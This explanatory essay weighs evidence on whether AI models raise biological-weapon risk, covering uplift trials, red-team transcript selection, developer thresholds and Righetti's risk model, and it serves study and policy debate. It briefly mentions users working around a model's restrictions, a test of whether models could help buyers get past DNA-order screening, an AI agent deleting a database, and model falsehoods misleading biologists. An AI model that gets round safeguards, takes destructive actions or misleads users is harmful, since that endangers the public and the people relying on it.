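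A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The extra team skilled at bypassing safeguards got the highest score of all 15, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Its score is also not quite comparable with the others, because fewer experts judged it and they skipped a group discussion that had lowered every other plan's score by more than half a point on average.

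The models' safeguards also complicate RAND's result. Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, and teams using Model B lost time checking its answers and working around its restrictions. The result is therefore better evidence about those models as ordinary users encountered them in 2023 than about what they could have done without safeguards.

OpenAI published a larger study in the same month. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version with few safeguards. According to *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, participants answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, and graders scored the answers from 0 to 10.

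In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

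### Whether "not significant" meant "no effect"

In both the RAND and OpenAI studies, the difference could have been zero or large enough to matter, and in OpenAI's, all four differences above favoured GPT-4. Many readers drew a stronger conclusion than the data allowed. Two widely shared summaries were titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

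Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also criticised how RAND and OpenAI described their studies. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack, but its study had measured only the quality of plans. OpenAI referred to uplift in creating biological threats, although its participants had only looked for information. OpenAI's scoring also gave no credit for anything after a missed step. Someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong, which would make a real benefit harder to see.

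The sharpest dispute was about a statistical correction. A researcher who makes ten comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.5% for each. OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, and critics pointed out that its results would have been statistically significant without the correction.

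Such corrections prevent false alarms but cause studies to miss more real effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a certain effect at the 5% threshold has only about a 50% chance at the 0.5% threshold. That trade-off is reasonable in most research, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend publishing results both with and without the correction, as well as the size of the effect and its uncertainty. On that approach, the fairest summary of OpenAI's study is that GPT-4 probably helped a little with finding information.

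### What later trials added

By mid-2026, researchers had published about eleven biology uplift trials, which compared people with and without AI, and those using written tasks increasingly found clear gains. Zhang and colleagues measured a fourfold improvement, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference between those scores was statistically significant, although none of the plans was fully workable.

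In a 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, biologists who used AI to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar kind of bacterium did slightly worse than those who worked without it, though the difference was not significant. The AI users apparently did worse because the models' false statements misled them. The Active Site trial, which tested laboratory work, found no significant gain from AI on its main measure. No published trial had given AI to experienced scientists doing physical laboratory work.

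The critics of 2023 were therefore right that the evidence of the time did not show that models had an advantage over the internet. Controlled trials have since confirmed, for written tasks, the forecast that better models would help more. The earlier exercises still deserve almost no weight on this point, because a correct forecast does not make the experiment that accompanied it better evidence.

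### Striking cases without a total

Uplift trials report averages, but most readers first hear about AI misuse through a single conversation. Suppose each of a red team's conversations with a model has an independent 2% chance of producing an answer that looks alarming. In 200 conversations, the team has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one such answer (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). It would expect to see four, and could publish the worst. A reader who sees only that one would learn almost nothing about the model, because nearly any model tested that many times would have produced something similar.

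Suppose a safer model gives alarming answers 2% of the time and a more dangerous one does so 10% of the time. In 200 conversations, a team would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one alarming answer from the safer model and a nearly 100% chance from the more dangerous one. The likelihood ratio of "we found an alarming answer" is therefore about 1.02, so this finding should barely change a reader's view of which model was tested. The total is much stronger evidence, though the team could publish the same frightening transcript whether it found 4 alarming answers or 20. Finding 20 is about 20 million times as likely with the more dangerous model, while finding 4 is about 28,000 times as likely with the safer one.

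Real evidence would never be that decisive, since testers follow up on promising answers and their conversations are not independent. But the calculation shows how much information can be lost when the total is missing. The transcripts that testers gave to The New York Times came without a total, so seven specialists could judge whether the answers were worrying but not how typical they were.

Selection can also happen before anybody picks a transcript. Soice and colleagues said they published their classroom exercise because they judged the results "concerning enough to warrant publication". That is an understandable reason to warn people, but it means that readers would probably never have heard of the exercise if the chatbots had been useless. Readers also cannot know how many similar classes found chatbots useless.

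A single genuine case can still prove that something is possible, such as an AI agent breaking into a well-defended network. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction in discussing how to review records of AI agents' work. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that an agent sometimes does something dangerous, such as deleting a database, but estimating how reliably it completes a task takes much more evidence.

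A single case matters more if an attacker can reuse it. If a model writes a working exploit, anyone with a copy can run it on other machines that have the same flaw, even if the model failed in 99 other attempts. A general method for bypassing safeguards can also be copied. A promising plan for a biological weapon is different because no one has shown that it works. It would therefore be a mistake to discount a case like the exploit because it was hand-picked, but that objection is strong against the plan.

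### Methods that outsiders cannot check

Companies run many of the most important tests themselves and publish only summaries. In the Epoch AI review *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published about the biological risks of their models. They found that most of the tests, apart from public benchmarks, came with too little detail for an outsider to tell what they measured. They found no published tests of biological risk for four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

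Anthropic was the most forthcoming of the eight, with ten tests for its model Claude Opus 4. In one of them, a 2025 uplift trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with AI and some with only the internet. The internet group averaged 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that performance, but it did not publish the scoring rubric.

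Ho and Berg pointed out that the threshold, five times 25%, was 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached it, however dangerous. Anthropic's summary did not give the range of possible scores.

The rubric matters because a ratio depends on which parts of a plan earn points. Suppose a rubric gives 20 points for difficult steps, and people without AI average 2 while people with AI average 8. The ratio is 4. If the rubric also gave 20 points for easy steps that everybody gets right, the averages would be 22 and 28, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3, although the plans are the same. A reader who sees the ratio without the rubric cannot tell a small effect from one diluted by easy points. If people without AI score almost nothing, a trivial gain can also produce an enormous ratio.

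Anthropic had a good reason for some of this secrecy. A detailed rubric for planning a biological attack would list the steps that matter most, and an attacker could use it as a guide. But Ho and Berg note that developers often leave out harmless facts too, including the range of possible scores, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and who did the red-teaming.

A missing rubric should count against a result less than a missing score range. A careful developer would withhold the rubric whether its trial was good or bad, so its absence reveals little about the trial's quality, but the developer would have no such reason to withhold the range. Either omission leaves readers relying partly on the developer's word, so the result deserves less weight than one that outsiders can check.

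Secrecy causes a harder problem when researchers use hidden evidence to argue for new laws. During the dispute over *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee said that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think is too dangerous to share, and that critics should allow for this. The same employee admitted that someone who had misunderstood secret evidence would still be wrong. The essay's author replied that such an organisation should invite its critics to examine the evidence and pay them for their time. This seems the better rule for anything that affects the public, because the dangerous details stay protected and people don't all have to accept the conclusion on faith.

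### Incentives in both directions

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down the danger of their models. If a developer announces that its new model is very good at hacking, customers and investors may conclude that it will also be good at ordinary programming. A reassuring result can be just as valuable, because it lets the developer avoid stronger safeguards, which cost money and may delay a release. Ho and Berg therefore worry that developers will test too little or report less than they find.

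When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and it added stronger protections as a precaution. The announcement may have made the model look impressive, but it also committed Anthropic to extra work, so exaggeration is a less likely explanation than it would be if the company had advertised a danger and changed nothing. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, even though they did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build these weapons.

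Researchers outside the companies have interests too. *Propaganda or Science* reports that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had supported most of the organisations behind the papers it criticises, giving SecureBio about $1.4 million. The essay suggests that the funder may have wanted research that supported a ban on open models. In the discussion that followed, an employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project it had asked for, and guessed that the AI safety community's interests had more influence on the choice of topics.

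Outsiders cannot test either account, and funding does not make a finding false. It is more useful to check whether the study could have produced a result its funders would have disliked. A trial with a control group could produce such a result about uplift, but the 2023 exercises could hardly have done so.

Walsh notes that a company paying for tests of its own product will face suspicion, but that a university or non-profit may not get access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. The testers with the fewest conflicts of interest may therefore have to test a different model from the one in question.

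### Reproducing the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Limited access was one obstacle to checking Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview had turned recent Firefox security patches into working exploits. Anyone can confirm that the patches exist, and a specialist who has the exploit can test it on a copy of Firefox from before the patch. But a reviewer would need the full record of the model's work to establish that it wrote the exploit without help, and would have to run the same version of the model on the same patches again to check the success rate.

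In the UK institute's tests, the model completed a simulated network attack. This is independent evidence that it is good at hacking, but the tests did not repeat the Firefox work. An outside team that failed to match Anthropic's results might have used the early, weaker version of the model that Epoch AI described. Anthropic did not make the model freely available, so most researchers could only try similar tasks with other systems.

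Experiments with other systems can support part of the claim. Heelan's QuickJS exploits, for example, came from publicly available models, which makes it easier to believe that a stronger model could produce them too. They also weaken any suggestion that Mythos Preview is uniquely dangerous. A weaker model's failure would be almost no evidence about what Mythos Preview can do.

A reproduction can also be too easy, because once a company has announced a flaw, outsiders know where to look. For example, a program might have 1,000 sections of code, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model spots the flaw 90% of the time when shown that section, but it also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound sections. A researcher who shows it only the faulty section could report a successful reproduction. If the same model searched the whole program, it would raise about 100 false alarms along with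 finding the real flaw. To reproduce the original achievement, the model has to search the whole program, and the researcher has to count the false alarms.

### Making results easier to check

Researchers can prevent some of these disputes by pre-registering a study, that is, recording its design and planned analysis before collecting data. If OpenAI had published its statistical threshold in advance, critics could still have called it too strict, but nobody could have wondered whether the company chose it after seeing the results. Open registration is difficult for dangerous subjects, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes review plans before a study begins and keep them in a restricted-access repository.

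Red teams that publish examples should also report how many conversations they had, how many looked dangerous and who made that judgment. This information would not help an attacker. Adding a comparison group that has only the internet is more expensive, but it can show whether the model helps people more than the internet alone does, which no number of transcripts can show. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, likewise call for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

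For AI agents, outside reviewers should read the records of what the system did as well as its final score. Kirgis and colleagues describe two scoring faults, each of which led evaluators to underestimate a different model, one by 16% and the other by 17%. In their own study of a customer-service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could reliably do. A second team that only reproduced the scores would have repeated these errors.

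Having a third party repeat a test is most useful when the new team can choose its own methods and publish whatever it finds. Ho and Berg suggest trusting evaluators such as the British and American government institutes, SecureBio and RAND more than developers' own tests. But the quality of an outside group's repeat depends on its access to the model, and the group should report exactly which version it used and which safeguards were on.

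Reassuring results need the same treatment. If a red team has 200 conversations and finds nothing alarming, the true rate of alarming answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That would mean up to about 15,000 in a million similar conversations. The red team's result would be poor evidence that a persistent attacker would never get an alarming answer, though it would be good evidence that such answers are uncommon.

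Companies can select reassuring studies just as critics can select frightening transcripts. Suppose a model gives real uplift, but each small trial has only a 30% chance of detecting it. A company that runs three such trials has about a 97% chance of getting at least one that finds no significant effect (1 − 0.3³). If it publishes only that one, readers will see a properly controlled, statistically sound study that appears to show a dangerous model is safe. They could discover the selection only if the company had to disclose the other two trials.

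## From a capability result to a risk estimate

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any specialist who had taken it. If several independent teams repeated the test and got the same score, that would settle the capability claim that the system can answer about half of a certain set of hard laboratory questions. A matching risk claim, with invented figures, might be that releasing GPT-5.6 Sol raises the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic from 0.1% to 0.3%. Nobody could work out the real figures from the test score.

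### What a risk claim adds

Anyone who makes the risk claim has to add at least eight premises:

| Premise | Question |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | How many people have the education and money to attempt an attack? |
| Intent | How many of them would try in a given year? |
| Access | Could they get the system to help, despite its safeguards? |
| Skill | Could they act on its answers in a laboratory? |
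| Success | How often would a serious attempt produce a working weapon? |
| Alternatives | How often would the same people have succeeded without AI? |
| Defences | How often would suppliers, police or health authorities stop them? |
| Severity | How many people would a successful attack harm? |

Most objections to laboratory demonstrations are about the premises that link a capability result to a risk estimate. Even if hardly any terrorists want an epidemic, novices would fail in the lab and the internet offers the same help, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 54%. These objections undermine only the risk claim. Faulty scoring, or test questions that had leaked into the training data, would undermine the capability claim too, because the system might not have the ability its testers reported.

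Some claims fall between a capability result and a risk estimate. "This chatbot helps novices plan better than a search engine does" describes what a system can do, but it also compares the system with an alternative, so a missing control group is enough to undermine it.

The 2023 classroom exercise could show only what the chatbots would answer, but Soice and colleagues, quoted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, wrote that their results suggested language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". That claim about risk depends on assumptions about skill and defences that the exercise did not test.

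Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of publishing a capability result and saying nothing about risk. Readers will then supply the missing premises themselves, usually without noticing. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial AI models on chemical and biological questions, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get harmful help, and how usable its answers were when it complied. The paper introduces this work by saying that regulators cannot tell which model "poses greater risk", and it names the third measure "harm".

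Jin and colleagues explain that their scores do not measure realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent and the setting. They assume an attacker without a laboratory. Their automated judge scored answers about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so they use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. But a regulator who sees only a column headed "harm" could easily mistake a ranking of written answers for a ranking of likely casualties.

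### The same attack with and without AI

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) proposes a more explicit comparison. It describes risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and pairs every scenario with a copy in which the attacker also has AI. For one scenario with probability p and consequence c, the added risk is then:

added risk = (p × c with AI) − (p × c without AI)

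Suppose 100 would-be attackers face the same obstacle. Of these, 30 would succeed with or without AI, 55 would fail either way, 10 would succeed only with AI, and 5 would succeed only without it because AI would mislead them. A demonstration would show 40 people succeeding with AI, but 35 would have succeeded without it, so AI would have added only five successes.

An attack with worse potential consequences can also be less likely to succeed. A more dangerous strain of bacteria may be harder for a poisoner to obtain, and a severe outbreak may bring a faster public health response. An AI system that helps with a deadlier weapon therefore doesn't necessarily increase the risk as much as the weapon's deadliness suggests.

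*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* argues that the numbers would be hard to fill in, because the data for most steps do not exist and making AI-designed pathogens to see whether they work would itself be dangerous. It suggests treating an AI system's capability as a stated assumption and asking what would follow if it were true.

### The demand for analysis of the whole path

In their 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to study every stage between an attacker's first idea and the release of a pathogen, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories. They thought too many assessments looked only at what AI systems know about biology. A system could make planning much easier but hardly change the number of attacks if most attackers fail at a later stage for reasons AI does not affect.

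Peppin and colleagues found four studies of language models as a source of information and plans: the classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test of Anthropic's Claude 3. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked on three of the four studies. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at any later stage.

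They also looked at specialised AI tools that predict or design biological molecules. They found no known case of anyone using these tools to cause harm, and thought only states and highly skilled users could currently misuse them. Training data for these tools are expensive and scattered, and a design still has to work in a laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available literature suggested no immediate risk from existing systems, but added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk. Even with that caveat, "no immediate risk" was a stronger conclusion than four small or poorly documented studies could support. A heading in the review describes every comparison with the internet as non-significant, although the table beneath it lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear. A safer conclusion would have been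 that nobody had yet shown a meaningful increase.

The evidence on information and planning has changed a lot since then. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 AI systems had overtaken human experts on most public biology benchmarks and were approaching the maximum score. Later controlled trials found clear gains on written tasks, though the Active Site trial found none on its main measure of laboratory work. Nobody has publicly tested whether AI helps people obtain restricted materials or hide a laboratory, so it is still reasonable to ask for analysis of the whole path.

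### Righetti's model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made such an analysis for one threat model. The attacker is an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who makes a known virus and tries to cause an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities:

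deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

"People" covers those who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory. Operational success is the share of that smaller group who could also obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid detection. Willingness is the yearly rate at which such people would make a serious attempt.

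Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. Teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5 on that scale.

The table gives the central estimates, with arrows where the AI scenario changes them. The last row is the product of the four rows above it, expressed per century.

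| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

Adding the three groups gives about 0.8 capable attempts per century without AI and 5.6 with it. Righetti estimates that one in five such attempts would cause an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%.

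The published figures differ slightly because they are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew every quantity from a range, and medians from skewed ranges need not multiply exactly. The median yearly probability rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%), which the abstract rounds to 1.0%. The mismatch is larger for deaths. An epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average in the model, and 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000, but the published figure is 14,000 a year, up from 2,000. A few enormous epidemics raise the average but have much less effect on a median.

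The difference between the mean and the median matters to anyone using the model to make decisions, because expected harm depends on the mean. The mean is higher than the median when a few simulations give very bad results. If the simulated probabilities are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the published intervals imply means of about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, both more than twice the headline figures.

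Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their medians were lower, at 0.1% without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). Among the six experts alone, the median rose threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, whereas Righetti had estimated a sevenfold rise. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Some also disagreed so strongly that their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

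### Which assumptions matter most

The 10-point gain among graduates accounts for only about a third of the rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, the central estimates give a rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase depends on assuming that the same AI would also double the success of biology PhDs, help people without science degrees, and make graduates and other people twice as willing to try. A trial of science graduates would not test any of these assumptions.

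Righetti leaves the estimated chance of operational success unchanged. Righetti reasons that AI would improve people's plans, but that this would be roughly offset because the additional people who could now make a virus would be less able than those who already could.

Willingness affects the yearly probability more than any other assumption. The model's range for biology PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million a year, a hundredfold spread, compared with a fourfold spread for the chance of an epidemic. One reference point was past cases of people seeking biological agents, which suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Another was the rate at which Americans have tried to kill their presidents, about 0.1 per million. Experts who forecast the rate for biology PhDs gave much higher figures, roughly 1 to 100 per million. Righetti treated these as an upper limit because some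 of the experts seemed to have misread the question.

The public record may also miss many plots. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended such attacks.

Raising only the willingness of biology PhDs, from 0.3 to 1 per million, increases the estimate from 0.16% to 0.43% without AI and from 1.1% to 1.7% with AI. The absolute risk rises, but AI now multiplies it by about four instead of seven, because a larger share of the risk comes from people who were already capable without AI.

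The relative effect is less uncertain than the two probabilities because much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both scenarios equally. The overlap between the wide intervals therefore doesn't imply that AI could make no difference. In the AI scenario, the risk from biology PhDs doubles, the risk from science graduates rises 22-fold and the risk from other people rises 20-fold. The overall increase must therefore lie between twofold and 22-fold, whichever group causes most of the risk today. This range is valid only if AI has the assumed effect on each group.

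Assumptions can also reinforce each other. Righetti found that expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only graduates' laboratory success was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their willingness to attack was raised to 1 per million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. If easier methods attract more attackers, a study that measures only skill could badly underestimate the added risk.

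The assumed gain of 10 points may be too high. Everyone in a three-month trial is supposed to continue for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would last that long. On the other hand, a few would continue for years and might succeed where a trial participant would not. The models of mid-2025 probably provided a gain of less than 10 points, since the upper end of the Active Site trial's interval was 6.9 points, and that was for a virus easier to make than influenza.

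The results also leave out states, larger groups and other weapons, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. They also describe the risk before any new safeguards. In a further scenario where AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus, the yearly probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic is deadlier.

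### Why developers' thresholds describe capabilities

Developers' safety policies exist to limit harm, but most of their thresholds describe what a model can do. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that crossed it needed stronger protections against misuse and theft. In March 2025 Anthropic added another threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources.

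OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

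The main reason for this wording is that a developer can test whether a model helps a science graduate, but not how many graduates want to start an epidemic. If the rule were to act whenever a model added half a percentage point to the yearly risk, the decision would depend mostly on a guess about that number. Two developers with equally capable models could then reach opposite decisions, and a developer that wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards could guess low.

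These thresholds still include some assumptions about risk. They specify who receives the help, and words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" imply a comparison with what that person could do otherwise. They leave out the number of attackers, their intent and most outside defences. Setting the thresholds required judging that a model with such a capability would be dangerous enough to justify protection under the conditions at the time. If every DNA supplier later screened its orders well, the same capability would carry less risk, but the threshold would still apply until somebody revised it.

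A risk model like Righetti's is useful for checking that judgement. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic cost reaches "hundreds of billions of dollars". Righetti concludes that the AI scenario would meet this definition because it adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion using US government figures for the value of a life. The death toll supports that conclusion better than the dollar figure, since $100 billion is less than "hundreds of billions". The 12,000 is also an average across years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic, while a rare year could have millions of deaths.

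### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections in May 2025 without saying that the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and it said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks meant to stand in for weapons work.

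"Not shown to be safe" is a much weaker claim than "shown to be dangerous". Citing Anthropic's decision as proof that Claude Opus 4 could help a graduate build a weapon confuses the two, and so does calling the decision unjustified because no such proof existed. Ho and Berg largely agreed with the precaution because the tests could no longer exclude the danger, but they did not claim that the tests had demonstrated it.

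A benchmark's results can be much better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. Ho and Berg say a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous". This is because a model may need to know the answers to help an attacker, but knowing them may not be enough.

Suppose 95% of dangerous models would pass a benchmark, but so would 60% of harmless ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (95%/60%), which raises a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous to only 15%. A fail has a ratio of 0.125 (5%/40%), which lowers the same prior to about 1.4%.

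As models improve, the test stops providing this kind of reassurance. Once 95% of harmless models pass too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10% whatever the result. This is roughly what happened when AI systems reached the top of the public biology benchmarks. Developers could no longer use low scores to rule out danger, though the high scores did not prove that the systems were dangerous.

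A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's full capability. If weak elicitation caused 35% of dangerous models to fail the original benchmark, a fail would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 and would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9%. The test also has to measure something attackers need from the model, since a model that fails at reading scientific diagrams might still help someone who can read them.

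Showing that a model is dangerous requires a test that harmless models would rarely pass, such as a trial in which novices do difficult laboratory work with the model's help. If half of dangerous models would produce a clear gain in such a trial, and only 5% of harmless ones would appear to, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 53%. The trial would also miss half of the dangerous models, so a null result would lower the probability only to about 5.5%. Developers therefore also need easier tests, which can clear weak models because dangerous ones would rarely fail them.

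Many capable models will fall between the two, and a developer may have to decide on safeguards before it knows which one a model is closer to. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a model would have the effects in Righetti's AI scenario. The published estimate for that scenario is an increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year, so the model's expected harm would be 1,800 deaths a year. Safeguards that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save an average of 180 lives a year. That could justify a filter that occasionally inconveniences biologists, but it would be a much weaker argument for withholding a model that helped them develop vaccines.

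## Whether discounting leaves any evidence before harm occurs

A developer choosing safeguards needs evidence about its model before anyone misuses it. Defenders of testing say that the usual objections, applied without limit, would leave the developer with none. Their argument has three steps:

1. An ethical test takes place under controlled conditions, uses people who have permission to take part, and stops before it hurts anyone.
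2. A critic can therefore always object that the conditions were artificial, that the operators were not real attackers, or that no harm followed.
3. Anyone who thinks such an objection cancels a result completely can learn about the danger only from real harm.

Few critics say they would wait for an epidemic, but some come close. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several calls for policymakers to wait for better evidence. In one, a 2024 letter opposing a Californian AI safety bill, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties or weapons. Read literally, this standard requires casualties to occur before lawmakers act. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal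 risk, meaning what it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. A controlled trial can measure part of that risk without harming anyone, so his standard allows for evidence before harm occurs.

The argument works only against outright dismissal, which means giving every possible test result a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. A critic who partially discounts a result, cutting its ratio from 5 to 1.5, still counts it as evidence. Six independent results of that strength would have a combined ratio of about 11 (1.5⁶), enough to raise a 10% probability to about 56%. But six written tests that all leave out laboratory work are not independent, because they share that weakness, and the sixth adds little to the first five. A critic can therefore reasonably be unpersuaded by many similar tests and still be open to a different kind.

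The third step also leaves out other sources of knowledge. Police sometimes stop a plot before it hurts anyone, and theory can predict a danger nobody has seen. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that we can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. But that prediction rests on precise, well-tested physics, and no comparable theory predicts how a novice with a chatbot will do in a laboratory. Ozone depletion may be a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues cite a history of the ozone debate in which scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

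### What a better study can remove

A better study can answer objections that are specific to one study, but other objections would apply to any study an ethics board could approve.

| Objection | What researchers can do | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| The operators were experts | Recruit novices | Did this |
| The output was only text | Use physical tasks with a harmless virus | Did this |
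| There was no comparison | Assign people at random to a control group | Did this |
| The researchers chose the best results | Register the main measure and analysis in advance | Did this |
| Participants made too little effort | Allow more time and pay for success | Partly: eight weeks, unlimited attempts |
| Researchers supplied the materials | Make participants find their own, under supervision | Did not do this |
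| Nobody intended harm | Nothing | |
| There were no victims | Nothing | |

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for studies with precise threat models, clear controls and realistic conditions. The Active Site trial began six months later and met much of that request, so at least some critics were asking for something researchers could provide. The trial also shows how much care it takes to meet such requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network to keep the control group from using them, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI tools to help them study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

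Researchers could go further and give each participant a budget and an empty room, with a trusted team handling any dangerous or illegal steps. Some of the difficulty of getting materials can also be tested on a computer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) describes a SecureBio test of whether models could help a buyer get past the checks that some suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably produce designs that both worked and passed the checks. This result is evidence about an obstacle that the Active Site trial left out, although it covers only designs on a computer.

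No study can recruit people who want to cause an epidemic, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Someone with a grievance might work for years rather than a paid student's eight weeks, or might be less patient and less able than the student. The objection that participants aren't real attackers applies equally to reassuring results. RAND's 2024 study didn't use real attackers either, so critics who accepted its finding of no significant difference can't reject an alarming result merely because its participants were harmless.

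Laboratory tests involve no real attackers, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people would attempt misuse. This uncertainty belongs in the risk estimate, and discounting the test result for it as well would count it twice.

### Asking both sides in advance

A simple way to tell a discount from a dismissal is to ask the critic, before a study's results are known, which result would change their mind and by how much. A critic who can't name one has already dismissed the study. People who are alarmed should answer the same question, because there may be no result that would reduce their concern either.

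Probability theory limits the answers that either side can give. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is:

estimate now = P(positive) × estimate after a positive + P(negative) × estimate after a negative

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. They give a planned trial a 20% chance of finding a clear gain, which would raise their estimate to 30%. A null result must then lower it to 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If a null result would leave their estimate at 10%, a positive one should too. An alarmed person who counts positive results but explains away null ones is therefore being inconsistent, as is a critic who does the reverse.

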